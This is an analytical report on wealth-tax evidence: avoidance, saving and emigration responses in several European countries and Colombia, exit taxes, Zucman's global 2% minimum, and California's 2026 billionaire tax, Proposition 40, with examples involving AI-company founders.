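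Denmark is the main source of evidence that a wealth tax reduces saving. It charged 2.2% on roughly the richest 2% of households until the late 1980s, then cut the rate to 1% and doubled the exemption for married couples. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2019) compared couples who no longer owed the tax with similarly wealthy single people who still did. After eight years, the change had raised the couples' taxable wealth by 19%.

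For the top 1%, the researchers used people who had reached Denmark's cap on combined personal taxes as the comparison group, because a lower wealth tax rate gained them nothing. After eight years, the reform had raised the taxable wealth of people below the cap by 31%. About a fifth of that increase required no change in behaviour, because people who pay less tax have more left. The study's figure of 65% after thirty years comes from a model of how people save, and 22 of those years are a projection.

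Warren's adviser Gabriel Zucman co-wrote the Danish study, so its result would be hard to dismiss as the work of opponents of wealth taxes. But tax records cannot fully separate saving from evasion. Jakobsen and colleagues treat the response as saving in their model and accept that it may include some avoidance.

The response in Sweden was small. Until 2007, Swedes paid a 1.5% tax on wealth above a threshold. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Seim, 2017) used the number of people who declared wealth just below the threshold to estimate an elasticity between 0.09 and 0.27. The tax office sent people a form that already listed what banks had reported, and people had to add anything missing. *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?* (Seim, 2012), a draft based on about 58 million records, found that the cluster of people just below the threshold was due entirely to what they reported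 themselves. When the government moved the threshold, the cluster moved immediately, too fast for a change in saving to explain it. Men who had scored higher on the army's cognitive tests were also more likely to declare wealth just below the threshold.

Colombia had a sharper threshold. In 2010 people owed nothing if they had less than 1 billion pesos (about $520,000) in taxable wealth, but once they reached that amount they owed 1% of all of it, or about 10 million pesos. Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha compared declarations before and after this change and estimated an elasticity of 2. Across several reforms, the government immediately lost up to a fifth of the extra revenue it expected. Many people still declared less than 1 billion pesos two years after the tax ended, apparently because they feared another one. Yet 43% of those just above the threshold stayed there, although declaring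 slightly less would have left them with more money.

Colombians mostly understated business assets that no bank reported, and they inflated their debts. Some invented loans involving relatives or friends too poor to owe the tax, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Taxing wealth*. The very rich also used tax havens. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha's *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (2019) matched tax returns to the Panama Papers, files leaked in 2016 from a law firm that created shell companies, and found that people's declared assets fell by 10.9% after they set up an offshore entity.

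Ring found that Norwegian households saved more when they owed more wealth tax, contrary to what critics of such taxes expect. In 2010 the tax office began to estimate house values with a statistical model that valued similar houses differently on either side of certain district boundaries. The owners therefore owed different amounts of wealth tax for reasons unrelated to their own saving. For each additional krone of tax, households increased their net financial saving by 3.76 kroner, mainly by working longer. This makes sense for people near retirement who want a certain income in old age. It is weak evidence of how a founder with $20 billion would respond, because the founder will not postpone retirement to pay the tax.

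The table shows the Danish results as Brülhart and colleagues converted them to a one-point change, so the figures are smaller than the totals above.

| Country | Who pays or paid | Time allowed | Do banks report balances? | Effect of a one-point tax rise on declared wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Top 4% | Immediate | Yes | −0.1% to −0.3% |
| Colombia, 2010 | Top 0.1% | Immediate | Yes, but with few checks | −2% |
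| Denmark, moderately wealthy | 98th to 99th percentile | 8 years | Yes | −17% |
| Denmark, very wealthy | Top 1% | 8 years | Yes | −25% |
| Switzerland | Top third | 5 years | No | −43% |
| Norway | Top 15% | Several years | Yes | +28% |

### Why the results are so far apart

A French reform gives unusually direct evidence of the importance of third-party reporting, in which a bank, employer or company tells the tax office what a taxpayer owns or earns. The reform allowed people below a certain level of wealth to file much less detail. Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024) found in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* that the declared wealth of those affected then grew about 20% more slowly each year. Their wages and investment income, which third parties reported, did not respond. Changes in tax rates had very small effects, so the amount of information people had to file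 mattered more than the rate.

Estimates of avoidance also depend heavily on the method of measurement. A study of people just below a threshold misses anyone far above it who hides half their fortune. In Switzerland, Brülhart and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 from people just below the exemption thresholds, but 43 from changes in tax rates. Swiss taxpayers were about three times as responsive as Swedish ones by the threshold method, but appear 150 times as responsive if one compares the two countries' headline figures.

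Swiss cantons are also small enough that people can move to another one and keep their jobs. If moving and house prices made up the same share of the response across Switzerland as they did in Lucerne, removing them would reduce the Swiss estimate from 43% to about 24%. The response was even larger in the Norwegian municipality of Bø, which cut its rate from 0.85% to 0.35% in 2021. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023) estimates that taxable wealth there rose 66.6% per percentage point cut, mostly because rich people moved in from elsewhere in Norway.

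That is almost the same as the figure for the richest Danes, whose banks did report their accounts, so bank reporting cannot be the whole explanation. Danes still declared unlisted companies, foreign assets and private loans themselves, and may have done so more honestly when the tax rate fell. They may also have saved more. The largest saving response that Brülhart and colleagues consider possible in Lucerne equals about 11% per percentage point, not far below the 17% for moderately wealthy Danes. If lower saving reduced wealth by that much, the loss would matter, and better enforcement would not recover it.

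The American Economic Association's *Wealth taxes (and how to evade them)* (2017) concluded that Sweden's wealth tax could still redistribute wealth even if some people cheated, because Seim had found no change in saving, income or investments.

### Bank information and Colombia's disclosure scheme

Hiding money abroad has become harder since most of these studies' data ended. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks report foreign customers' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the information to each customer's home country every year. Switzerland adopted the standard in 2017, so its tax officials can now learn about residents' accounts in countries such as Luxembourg. They still have no direct access to residents' accounts at Swiss banks, except in criminal cases.

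The United States has a separate law, FATCA, that requires foreign banks to report American customers. Brokers within the country report dividends and sales to the tax authorities, but not the year-end value of an ordinary investment account. A federal wealth tax would need to require them to report that value too. Neither system covers a house or painting that someone owns directly, so people can still hide money from the tax authorities by buying assets like these.

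Colombia also let evaders disclose hidden assets or false debts between 2015 and 2017 by paying a penalty, which rose from 10% to 11.5% and then 13%. *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021) reports that people disclosed wealth worth 1.73% of GDP. It also found that two-fifths of the richest 0.01% of taxpayers admitted to evasion, and that these evaders had concealed a third of their wealth offshore.

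Three years after first coming forward, the disclosers reported 49% more wealth and paid 39% more income tax than expected from a comparison with other taxpayers. People who hide an asset from a wealth tax usually also hide the income it produces, so finding the asset helps collect both taxes.

The fear of getting caught encouraged disclosure, as did the low penalty. The Panama Papers appeared halfway through the scheme, and three weeks later Panama agreed to exchange tax information with Colombia after years of refusal. The leak and the events that followed made people named in it 27 percentage points more likely to disclose, a ninefold increase, according to Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha. Colombia then made tax evasion a crime with a prison sentence of up to nine years. Most disclosers came forward between that change and the deadline, though nobody knows how much wealth stayed hidden.

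### What avoidance does to a revenue forecast

A 2% tax on $1 trillion of wealth would raise $20 billion a year if owners did not respond to it. At an elasticity of 10, which is between Colombia's immediate response and Denmark's response after eight years, declared wealth falls by about 10% for each 1% reduction in the share owners keep. The tax would therefore reduce declared wealth by 20%, to $800 billion, and raise $16 billion a year, $4 billion less than if owners did not respond.

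The effect on income tax depends on what happened to the missing $200 billion. At a 3% yield, it would have produced $6 billion a year in dividends and interest, taxed at 23.8%. If the owners hide both the assets and the income, or spend the money instead of investing it, the government loses another $1.4 billion a year. But income tax receipts do not change if the owners only understate the value of a family company and still declare its dividends.

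| Response | Wealth tax | Change in income tax | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Owners understate values by $200 billion | $16 billion | $0 | $16 billion |
| Owners hide $200 billion and its income | $16 billion | −$1.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Owners save $200 billion less | $16 billion | −$1.4 billion | $14.6 billion |

If bank reports later reveal half of the hidden assets, the government gains $2 billion in wealth tax and about $0.7 billion in income tax, but the reports do not restore wealth that people never saved.

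The Swiss elasticity of 43 would produce a far more pessimistic forecast. Applied linearly, it shrinks the base by 86% and leaves only $2.8 billion of wealth tax. If each additional increment of tax instead removes the same proportion of the remaining base, the base shrinks by 58% and the tax raises $8.4 billion. Neither forecast is reliable, because no canton in the study charged much more than 1%. Even with such large responses, the Swiss tax cuts did not pay for themselves. Lucerne's wealth tax revenue in 2015 was 8% lower than before it halved the rate, while Bern's was almost 4% higher.

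### An owner with one large shareholding

Most of these studies are a poor guide to avoidance by a founder with $20 billion of shares in one listed AI company. The Swiss and Norwegian taxes applied to large parts of the middle class, and Colombia did not tax individuals on shares in domestic companies because it had historically taxed the companies' own net worth.

The shares would be very hard to hide. American securities law requires directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their holdings publicly. A government can also get this information before a company goes public, as in Norway, where companies report the tax value of their unlisted shares to the tax authorities.

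A founder would also find it hard to understate the value of listed shares, since anyone can multiply the number of shares by the market price. The main way to do so would be to put the shares in a private holding company and claim that a stake in that company is worth less than the shares it holds. The law could prevent this by taxing the founder on the underlying shares. Valuation is a much bigger problem for unlisted AI companies.

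Saving less also means something different for a founder whose fortune came mostly from a rise in the share price rather than from setting aside salary. If the founder sells $1 billion of shares to buy yachts, somebody else buys the shares and the company keeps its computers. But the tax base can shrink if the buyer does not owe the wealth tax, such as an exempt pension fund or foreigner.

That leaves exempt assets, which the founder can acquire without selling any shares. Suppose the founder borrows $1 billion and buys art that the wealth tax exempts. The founder still owns $20 billion of shares but can deduct the debt, so taxable wealth falls to $19 billion. At a 2% rate, the founder saves $20 million a year in tax. Interest at 5% would cost $50 million a year, so the plan makes sense only if the art rises in value by at least 3% a year. To stop this, the OECD recommends that governments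 allow deductions only for debts used to buy taxable assets.

Gifts to charity can remove much larger amounts, but unlike a hidden account, a gift costs the founder the money.

A founder who wants to keep both the fortune and the shares has a stronger reason to lobby for an exemption like France's for people who run their own companies. Such an exemption could remove almost all of the $20 billion from the tax base without any hiding, borrowing or false valuation. Without one, a founder who keeps the shares has few ways to avoid much of the tax other than moving abroad.

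## Do the rich leave when their wealth is taxed?

Fear that rich owners would leave helped end Sweden's wealth tax in 2007. The Liberal politician Bengt Westerberg complained that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M had moved abroad. But a few famous cases are poor evidence of how many rich people leave or how much a country loses when they do.

### How many people go

*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) used Sweden's 2007 repeal of its wealth tax to measure emigration. It compared the richest 2% of households, who had paid the tax, with households in the top 20% but outside the top 10%, who had not. Before the repeal, the richest left more often. The gap closed within a year of the repeal, which cut departures among the richest by about 30%. Because few had been leaving, that was only about 5 fewer departures per 10,000 people each year.

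The study estimates that a one-point rise in the average wealth tax rate increases yearly departures by 0.17% of the wealthy population and reduces yearly arrivals by another 0.05%. Because newly rich people replace those who left, the long-run loss levels off at about eight years' worth, or about 1.8% of wealthy taxpayers. The study found similar responses when Denmark cut its wealth tax in 1989 and repealed it in 1997. The Danish result is more relevant to founders because Denmark, unlike Sweden, taxed business assets in full.

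The response in Norway was much larger. In 2022 the country raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million), and it also raised the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares households that had more than 100 million kroner with those that had 15 to 25 million, whose wealth tax hardly changed. The richer group's departure rate rose from 0.2% to more than 2% in a year. Scaled up to a one-percentage-point tax rise, that is about 10% of the group leaving in a year, roughly sixty times the Swedish estimate.

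Blandhol treats this figure as an upper bound. Some people may have brought forward a move they had already planned, or hurried to leave before Norway tightened its rules for emigrants, which it did that November. Norway also began counting 75% of a shareholding's value instead of 55%, so the effective rate for a household that owned only shares rose by about 0.36 points, not the 0.25 used in the estimate. Correcting for this alone lowers the 10% to about 7%. However, running a company from abroad is much easier now than it was in the 1990s, so the older Scandinavian figures may be too low for today.

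Moving within a country is easier still. When Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011, Madrid gave its residents a full credit against it. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2024) followed people who had declared wealth before the tax was suspended, and compared those above the new filing threshold with those just below it. Six years later, Madrid had about 7.5% more wealthy residents because of the tax, and the other regions had 1.7% fewer. Someone with €3 million saved up to €9,400 a year by moving. The results imply that a tax difference of one percentage point changes the number of wealthy residents by about 8%, more than four times the long-run Swedish effect.

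A person who moves from Barcelona to Madrid needs no visa or new language, and can be back for a meeting the same afternoon. Regional tax offices found that some people had fraudulently changed their address without moving, and it is hard to check where somebody with two homes really lives. Leaving Norway for tax purposes is harder. A person must have a permanent home abroad and spend fewer than 61 days a year in Norway, and neither they nor their close family may own a home there. For a parent with children at school in Oslo, this usually means moving the whole family. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn against applying their results to international moves. The results are a better guide to whether an American founder would move from California to Texas.

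### How much wealth goes with them

Counting the people who leave understates the wealth lost, because the richest are the most likely to leave. In the Swedish study, weighting departures by wealth raised the estimated effect of a one-point tax rise from 0.17% to 0.30% a year. In Norway, those in the top group who left had an average of 568 million kroner, about twice the average for those who stayed.

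The Norwegians who left in 2022 had paid 2.3% of the previous year's wealth tax revenue. Blandhol calculates that the higher rates would have raised revenue by 23% if nobody had moved. If people kept leaving at the 2022 pace, it would take about nine years to cancel that gain, even if nobody else in Norway became rich. Yet Blandhol also uses a model of the economy to project that wealth tax revenue eventually falls by 88%. The difference comes mostly from treating the response in one unusual year as permanent, so the projection deserves little weight until there are more years of data.

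Emigrants also stop paying other taxes. Wealthy Spaniards pay about six times as much income tax as wealth tax. The regions outside Madrid lost 5% of their wealth tax revenue and 2.5% of their income tax revenue, but the income tax loss was far larger in euros. In Sweden, people who left paid 66% less tax overall a year later, but only about 40% less after five years, because many had come back.

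Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for every dollar a higher Swedish wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted, 22 cents are lost to migration. Another 54 cents are lost because people who stay save less or avoid the tax, a figure based on the Danish reforms. Migration is the smaller loss, as the researchers stress, but the two together leave only 24 cents of each expected dollar, which makes the tax a disappointing source of revenue.

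These averages come from thousands of people, and they are much less useful when a few people hold most of the tax base. A country might tax 1,000 people with $400 billion between them, of whom one has $100 billion and the others have about $300 million each. If 20 of the 1,000 leave, the country loses 1.5% of its tax base if the richest person stays, and 26% if the richest person is among those who leave. A small country with one successful AI company could easily be in this position, and its revenue forecasts would then depend on predicting what two or three founders will do.

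### The companies left behind

A company can stay when its owner leaves the country. The Swedish study followed 298 departures by owners of private companies. Employment in their companies fell by about a third and investment by 22%, almost entirely because some of the companies disappeared from the business register. But 45% of those had merged into other Swedish companies. Counting the work that continued under the new owners reduces the losses by about 40%. The employees' earnings fell by 4.3% on average. Across the economy, a one-percentage-point rise in the wealth tax reduced employment by just 0.02% through emigration.

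In Norway, companies whose owners left between 2016 and 2020 had 12.6% less revenue over the following three years than companies whose owners stayed. The departures may not have caused the whole difference, since an owner may leave because the business is already in trouble.

The typical Swedish company in this group had about 14 employees, so it is a poor model for an AI laboratory with thousands of staff. In the ten departures that involved the most valuable businesses, the effect was much smaller than average. If the founder of a listed AI company no longer ran it and moved to Geneva, its engineers and data centres would stay where they were. Its profit might move too, but companies can shift profit wherever their founders live. A founder who still runs the company every day has a good reason to stay.

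### Charging people when they leave

An exit tax is charged when a person or company moves its tax residence abroad. For a person, the tax office usually values their shares on the day of departure, subtracts what they paid for them, and taxes the difference as if they had sold. This makes leaving expensive for someone with large unrealised gains, but it doesn't replace the wealth tax the country will lose in later years.

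People have often been able to escape exit taxes by waiting. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's exit tax because demanding the money immediately discouraged people from moving to another member state. European countries therefore let many emigrants postpone payment. France now cancels the tax on large holdings if the owner keeps the shares for five years after leaving.

Norway had a similar gap. Until November 29, 2022, an owner could leave with unrealised gains, wait five years, and then sell without owing Norwegian tax on them. The government ended the five-year rule that day, but emigrants could still postpone the tax indefinitely by not selling. People who have left since March 20, 2024 must now pay within twelve years, either in interest-free instalments or in one payment at the end with interest.

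Suppose a Norwegian founder has shares worth 1 billion kroner that cost almost nothing. Norway taxes such gains at about 38%, so a founder who left would owe about 378 million kroner in exit tax, or 31.5 million a year for twelve years. Staying would cost about 8.8 million a year in wealth tax, because Norway now counts shares at 80% of their value. The exit tax strongly deters a founder who never plans to sell, but is a weaker deterrent for one who was going to sell soon and would have owed most of the money in Norway anyway.

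An exit tax also gives ambitious people a reason to leave early, before their shares are worth much. If the share price collapses after the move, the emigrant may owe tax on a gain that no longer exists, unless the law reduces the bill. Blandhol modelled a much lighter exit tax, 1% of a company's market value. In the model, it turned the 1.3% loss of output from Norway's wealth tax increase into a small gain, because more of the most productive owners stayed. But wealth tax revenue still fell by 85%, so a charge this small would not protect the revenue if people are as mobile as the model assumes.

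A country can also continue to tax people for some years after they leave. Sweden treated emigrants as residents for five years if they still had strong economic ties there, and it could tax their capital gains for ten. Norway's general period is three years. Tax treaties weaken these rules because they often give the new country of residence the right to tax. Norway's treaty with Switzerland frees emigrants from Norwegian tax as of the first day. Sweden's treaty with Austria exempted capital gains, and Austria became a popular destination for wealthy Swedes. A government that wants a longer period must renegotiate such treaties with countries that benefit from the arrivals.

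### Taxing citizens wherever they live

The United States taxes its citizens' worldwide income even if they live abroad, with a credit for many foreign taxes. Eritrea is usually said to be the only other country that does something similar. If Congress applied the same rule to a wealth tax, an American founder who moved from San Francisco to Monaco would still owe the same amount.

To escape the tax, rich Americans would have to give up their citizenship, and the United States already has an exit tax on people who do. It treats those with $2 million or more as if they had sold everything they own the day before they gave it up, and exempts roughly the first $900,000 of gain. A founder with $20 billion of shares that cost almost nothing would owe about $4.8 billion, equal to twelve years of a 2% wealth tax. Senator Warren's plan would take 40% of net worth above $50 million from people who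 renounce citizenship.

An AI founder who gave up American citizenship before their company went public would owe tax on an earlier and probably lower valuation. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, gave up his in 2011, the year before the company's shares began trading. The rule covers people who have held a green card for most of the past fifteen years or so, but it does not cover foreigners who work in the United States on temporary visas. Even so, emigration is a much weaker objection to an American federal wealth tax than it was to the European ones.

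Other countries would struggle to copy this. The United States enforces FATCA, its reporting law for foreign banks, by threatening to withhold 30% of certain payments from America, and few other governments have similar power.

### Zucman's 2% minimum

If many countries taxed the very rich at a similar minimum rate, moving between them would save much less tax. In 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20, the group of large economies, it commissioned a plan for this from Gabriel Zucman. Under his proposal, each billionaire would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax every year, and income tax would count towards that minimum.

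An Anthropic founder with $20 billion would have to pay at least $400 million, or 2% of their wealth. If the founder sold $270 million of shares that year and paid $64 million in federal income tax, they would owe another $336 million. A billionaire whose income tax already exceeded 2% of their wealth would owe nothing more. Zucman estimated that the tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. He argued that a group of countries could start without the rest if they strengthened their exit taxes and collected some of the tax that the other countries did not charge.

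The Spanish evidence supports coordination. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that even Madrid, which gained wealthy residents from its zero rate, would collect more revenue in total if it agreed to a common positive rate. This is because, with a zero rate, Madrid gives up wealth tax on everyone who already lived there to attract a fairly small number of newcomers.

G20 finance ministers promised in July 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, and their leaders repeated the promise in November. They stressed each country's right to set its own taxes and did not agree on a rate or timetable. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, had already opposed a global agreement.

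France came closest to acting alone. Its version of the 2% minimum tax would apply to people with more than €100 million, about 1,800 households, and would keep taxing them for five years after they left France. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, but the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted against it in October by 228 to 172. The Assembly rejected several similar proposals on October 16, 2026 (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, deputies rejected the entire revenue part of the budget by 458 votes to none (Chauvin, *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée*, 2026). The Senate's right-wing and centrist majority rejected the 2% minimum again in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026).

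One French objection to a 2% wealth tax was that the founders of Mistral, which trains AI models in Paris, would not have the cash to pay it. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, so each of its three founders was worth more than €1 billion on paper. The tax would cost each of them over €20 million a year, far more than a start-up founder's salary. Zucman replied that they could pay in shares. That solves the cash shortage, but the founders would still lose about 18% of their holdings over ten years, and the government would need to decide what to do with the shares.

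Opponents also doubt that the tax is constitutional. France's Constitutional Council requires taxes on wealth to take account of people's ability to pay, and in 2012 it refused to let the government count profits kept in a holding company as the owner's income. A 2% minimum with no cap based on income might fail that test. Zucman answers that very rich people can choose how little income to report, so their income is a bad measure of what they can afford. He has a point, since France's old cap reduced the wealth tax most for these people. But he would need to persuade the Council, and if it insisted on a cap, the tax would lose much of its purpose.

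The revenue is also uncertain. Supporters expected about €20 billion a year, while a group of economists writing in Le Monde in 2025 expected about €5 billion after avoidance and emigration. The migration studies can't resolve this disagreement, because their estimates differ widely and neither Sweden nor Norway tried a rise as large as two points. Extended to a rise of that size, the Swedish estimate implies that France would eventually lose about 4% of the people who owe the tax, and the Norwegian estimate implies that it would lose 20% in the first year.

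For AI wealth, the biggest gap in the plan is the United States, where most of the largest owners live. If the United States does not take part, other countries would have to tax American founders themselves, perhaps in proportion to their companies' local sales. In 2025 the US government threatened higher taxes on foreign investors until the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum corporate tax. It would probably respond similarly to a foreign tax on American billionaires.

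## What happened when California tried to tax billionaires?

The United States has no federal wealth tax, so the closest test of one on American technology fortunes was in California. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. SEIU-UHW, a union of healthcare workers, sponsored it to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health insurance for low-income people.

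In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) counted 250 billionaires in the state, with a combined $2.3 trillion on July 1, 2026. Almost three-quarters of that wealth comes from technology. Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia hold 41% of the total. Saez also advised on the design of the tax, without pay.

### What the tax would have covered

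Under the proposal in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, people with at least $1.1 billion would have owed 5% of their whole fortune, not just the part above a threshold. To avoid a sudden large bill at $1 billion, the rate would have risen gradually from zero at that point to 5% at $1.1 billion. The tax owed would still have gone from nothing to $55 million over that range, or about 55 cents for each extra dollar of declared wealth, which would have given owners a strong reason to value their assets low.

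The tax would have applied only to billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and would have covered their worldwide wealth as of December 31, 2026. A billionaire who moved to Texas in March would still have owed it. Supporters chose a residence date ten months before the vote so that people could not avoid the tax by leaving during the campaign.

The measure excluded most pensions, as well as real estate that people owned directly, which California already taxes. It also excluded up to $5 million of art, vehicles and similar property. But unlike the old Swedish and French taxes, it had no exemption for people who run their own companies.

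Pledges to charity would rarely have reduced the tax. A pledge lowered taxable wealth only if the charity could legally enforce it and the donor had made it by October 15, 2025. Large gifts made after that date still counted as the giver's wealth, with no general exception for gifts to charity. An Anthropic founder who lived in California on the residence date and held $20 billion of shares would normally have owed about $1 billion, despite having pledged to give away 80% of them.

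### Extra votes and delayed payment

Founders often hold special shares that let them control a company while owning little of it. For unlisted companies, Proposition 40 presumed that a person's ownership stake was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 40% of the votes but only 8% of the shares in a $10 billion start-up would have a stake worth $800 million, too little to owe any tax. The presumption would have raised that value to $4 billion and the tax to $200 million, a quarter of what the founder actually owned. To avoid this, the founder would have needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumption was far too high, plus a certified appraisal.

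The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the measure, warned that this rule could break up founders' controlling stakes. Boll and colleagues think this fear is a misunderstanding. The rule exempted publicly traded assets, which the state would have valued at their market price, so it mostly concerned private companies. The wording was less clear about voting shares that are not themselves traded, such as Anthropic's Class F share, which carries half the votes but no right to any money. Anthropic's founders would have had to prove that this share did not make them owners of half the company, though they could easily have done so.

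By default, the measure valued an unlisted company at its book value plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit. This formula would badly undervalue a loss-making AI laboratory, so the measure also set a minimum equal to the company's valuation in any funding round within two years, unless the owner could prove that figure much too high. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. If it had stayed private, the May round would have made its founders' tax about two and a half times as large.

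Taxpayers could have paid in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. On a $1 billion bill, this would have added about $150 million. The instalments would have been based on the fortune's value on December 31, even if it shrank later. If the fortune had halved, the tax would have taken 10% of what was left.

Owners whose tax exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could also put the excess into a deferral account and pay 5% of whatever they later took out of the business. For example, a founder whose only asset was a $2 billion stake in a private start-up would owe $100 million without the account. If the founder used the account, they would owe $500 million after selling the stake for $10 billion, or nothing if the start-up failed. Owners still had this obligation if they moved to another state, and it passed to their estates when they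 died.

This was a sensible answer to the complaint that founders can't pay tax on shares they can't sell. It shared the risk between the founder and the state, although the state might have had to wait decades for its money.

### Who left before the deadline

Supporters submitted their first draft on October 21, 2025, with Kaufman Legal Group's *Request for Circulating Title and Summary* (2025). Under that draft, people who left California during 2025 would have owed three-quarters of the full tax. Tax lawyers Noonan, Kelly and Chase (2026) note that the supporters dropped this rule in November. The change gave billionaires about five weeks in which they could avoid the entire tax by leaving.

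Economists at Stanford University's Hoover Institution counted six publicly confirmed departures of billionaires between mid-October and January 1. In Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, they calculate that these six took nearly 30% of the tax base with them. Page and Brin must account for most of that, because together they own almost a quarter of California billionaire wealth.

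It is uncertain whether either of them left in time. California expects people to move most of their personal and business life elsewhere before it stops treating them as residents, so buying a house in Florida isn't enough. Page has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025, so he has a plausible case. Brin reportedly divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Google's offices in Silicon Valley. Boll and colleagues think Brin was very likely still a resident. They think three less wealthy billionaires, Peter Thiel, Don Hankey and Travis Kalanick, may have left in time.

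Billionaires who announce that they are leaving may still stay. The Hoover economists wrote that Zuckerberg had announced a move to Florida in early February. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reported that by November he had said he would stay in California for eight years, and Meta had agreed to help him cover the tax bill without reducing his stake in the company.

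All this evidence comes from press reports, property purchases and what billionaires said about their plans. The billionaires had reason to exaggerate, since threatening to leave could persuade voters to reject the tax. The state never had to decide where any of them lived for the purposes of Proposition 40. Noonan and colleagues thought the number of billionaires might fall by half if the measure passed. Between January and July, while the measure was still a proposal, the number of taxable billionaires rose from 240 to 250. But the increase reflects new fortunes from the AI boom as well as moves, so it does not show that few billionaires left.

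Investors also kept funding California start-ups, which received 60% of American start-up investment in 2025 and 82% in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 48% from 2006 to 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the increase, so the figures are weak evidence of whether smaller companies found it harder to raise money.

### From $100 billion to less than nothing

In an expert report on the website of the think tank ITEP, the tax's supporters estimated its revenue by taking 5% of the billionaires' combined wealth, then subtracting 10% to account for all avoidance, including moving away. The Hoover economists started with the same figures but estimated that the state would lose money.

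| Step in the Hoover calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion | $109.5 billion |
| Remove three people who had already left, and homes | $94.2 billion |
| Remove six people who reportedly left in late 2025 | $67.5 billion |
| Allow for departures that nobody reported | about $40 billion |
| Subtract future income tax lost | −$24.7 billion |

The critics were right about the first correction, because the supporters had counted Larry Ellison of Oracle, who left California in 2020. He alone added $12.3 billion to their estimate. Boll and colleagues later removed him, but by July the other billionaires had gained so much that the estimate was still $104 billion. If Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick all escaped the tax, it fell to $89 billion. The gap between $89 billion and the Hoover figure of $67.5 billion depends largely on where Brin lived and when each side measured the fortunes.

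The allowance for unreported departures is much harder to believe. It lowers revenue by another $27.5 billion, which at a 5% rate implies that $550 billion of wealth left the state unnoticed, nearly as much as Page and Brin own together. The economists based this allowance on studies of European wealth taxes, but most of those taxes were annual and gave people years to leave, while Californians had ten weeks. The Hoover team later lowered its revenue estimate to about $30 billion, partly because courts might strike down the tax.

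Lost income tax is the largest item, at about $65 billion. The economists treated the loss as permanent and converted it into a single sum in today's money by dividing the yearly loss by the discount rate minus the growth rate of the payments. Boll and colleagues say the study used 1.5% for that difference, which makes each dollar of yearly loss count as $67. The $65 billion therefore represents a loss of about $1 billion a year. At 5%, the same yearly loss would be worth $20 billion, and the tax would have left the state $20 billion better off even if it raised only $40 billion.

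The Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan budget adviser, expected a similar yearly loss at most. Its *Proposition 40* (2026) put the loss at less than $1 billion, against one-time revenue of "tens of billions of dollars". A white paper from CalTax, a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, cites a loss of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year. That seems far too high unless many people other than billionaires also left, since Boll and colleagues estimate that all the billionaires together pay roughly $3 billion in state income tax.

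The richest founders pay little state income tax because they seldom sell shares. Page paid an average of $76 million a year from 2019 to 2025. In three of those years, he and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth, although each man's share of the company's profits for the three years totaled about $10 billion. Page accounts for most of the $15 billion difference between the two estimates by Boll and colleagues, and even half of that difference equals about 100 years of his state income tax at the 2019–2025 average.

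Past tax payments may not predict what AI founders would pay, however. Anthropic's founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the listing, and California loses its tax on such a gain if the founder moves away before selling. The state has more income tax to lose from founders like these than from Page.

The two sides also disagree about whether departures would be permanent. Boll and colleagues argue that a one-time tax gives people no reason to stay away forever, and that if people leave because they expect more wealth taxes, an estimate should also include the revenue from those taxes. The Hoover economists reply that "one-time" taxes in California tend to come back. They cite higher income tax rates that voters approved temporarily in 2012 and later extended to 2030. They also say Proposition 40 would have permanently lifted a constitutional limit on taxing financial assets, but the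 final text seems to lift it only for the one-time tax.

Voters saw a much simpler version of this argument. The *Argument Against Proposition 40*, which opponents wrote for the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, stated that the tax "will cost California $25 billion". That figure was the average of 100,000 simulations, and the state had a net gain in 29% of them.

### A narrow defeat at ten to one

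Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax early and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but his office still objected and the talks failed. Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union, both usually allies of the Democrats, also opposed the tax.

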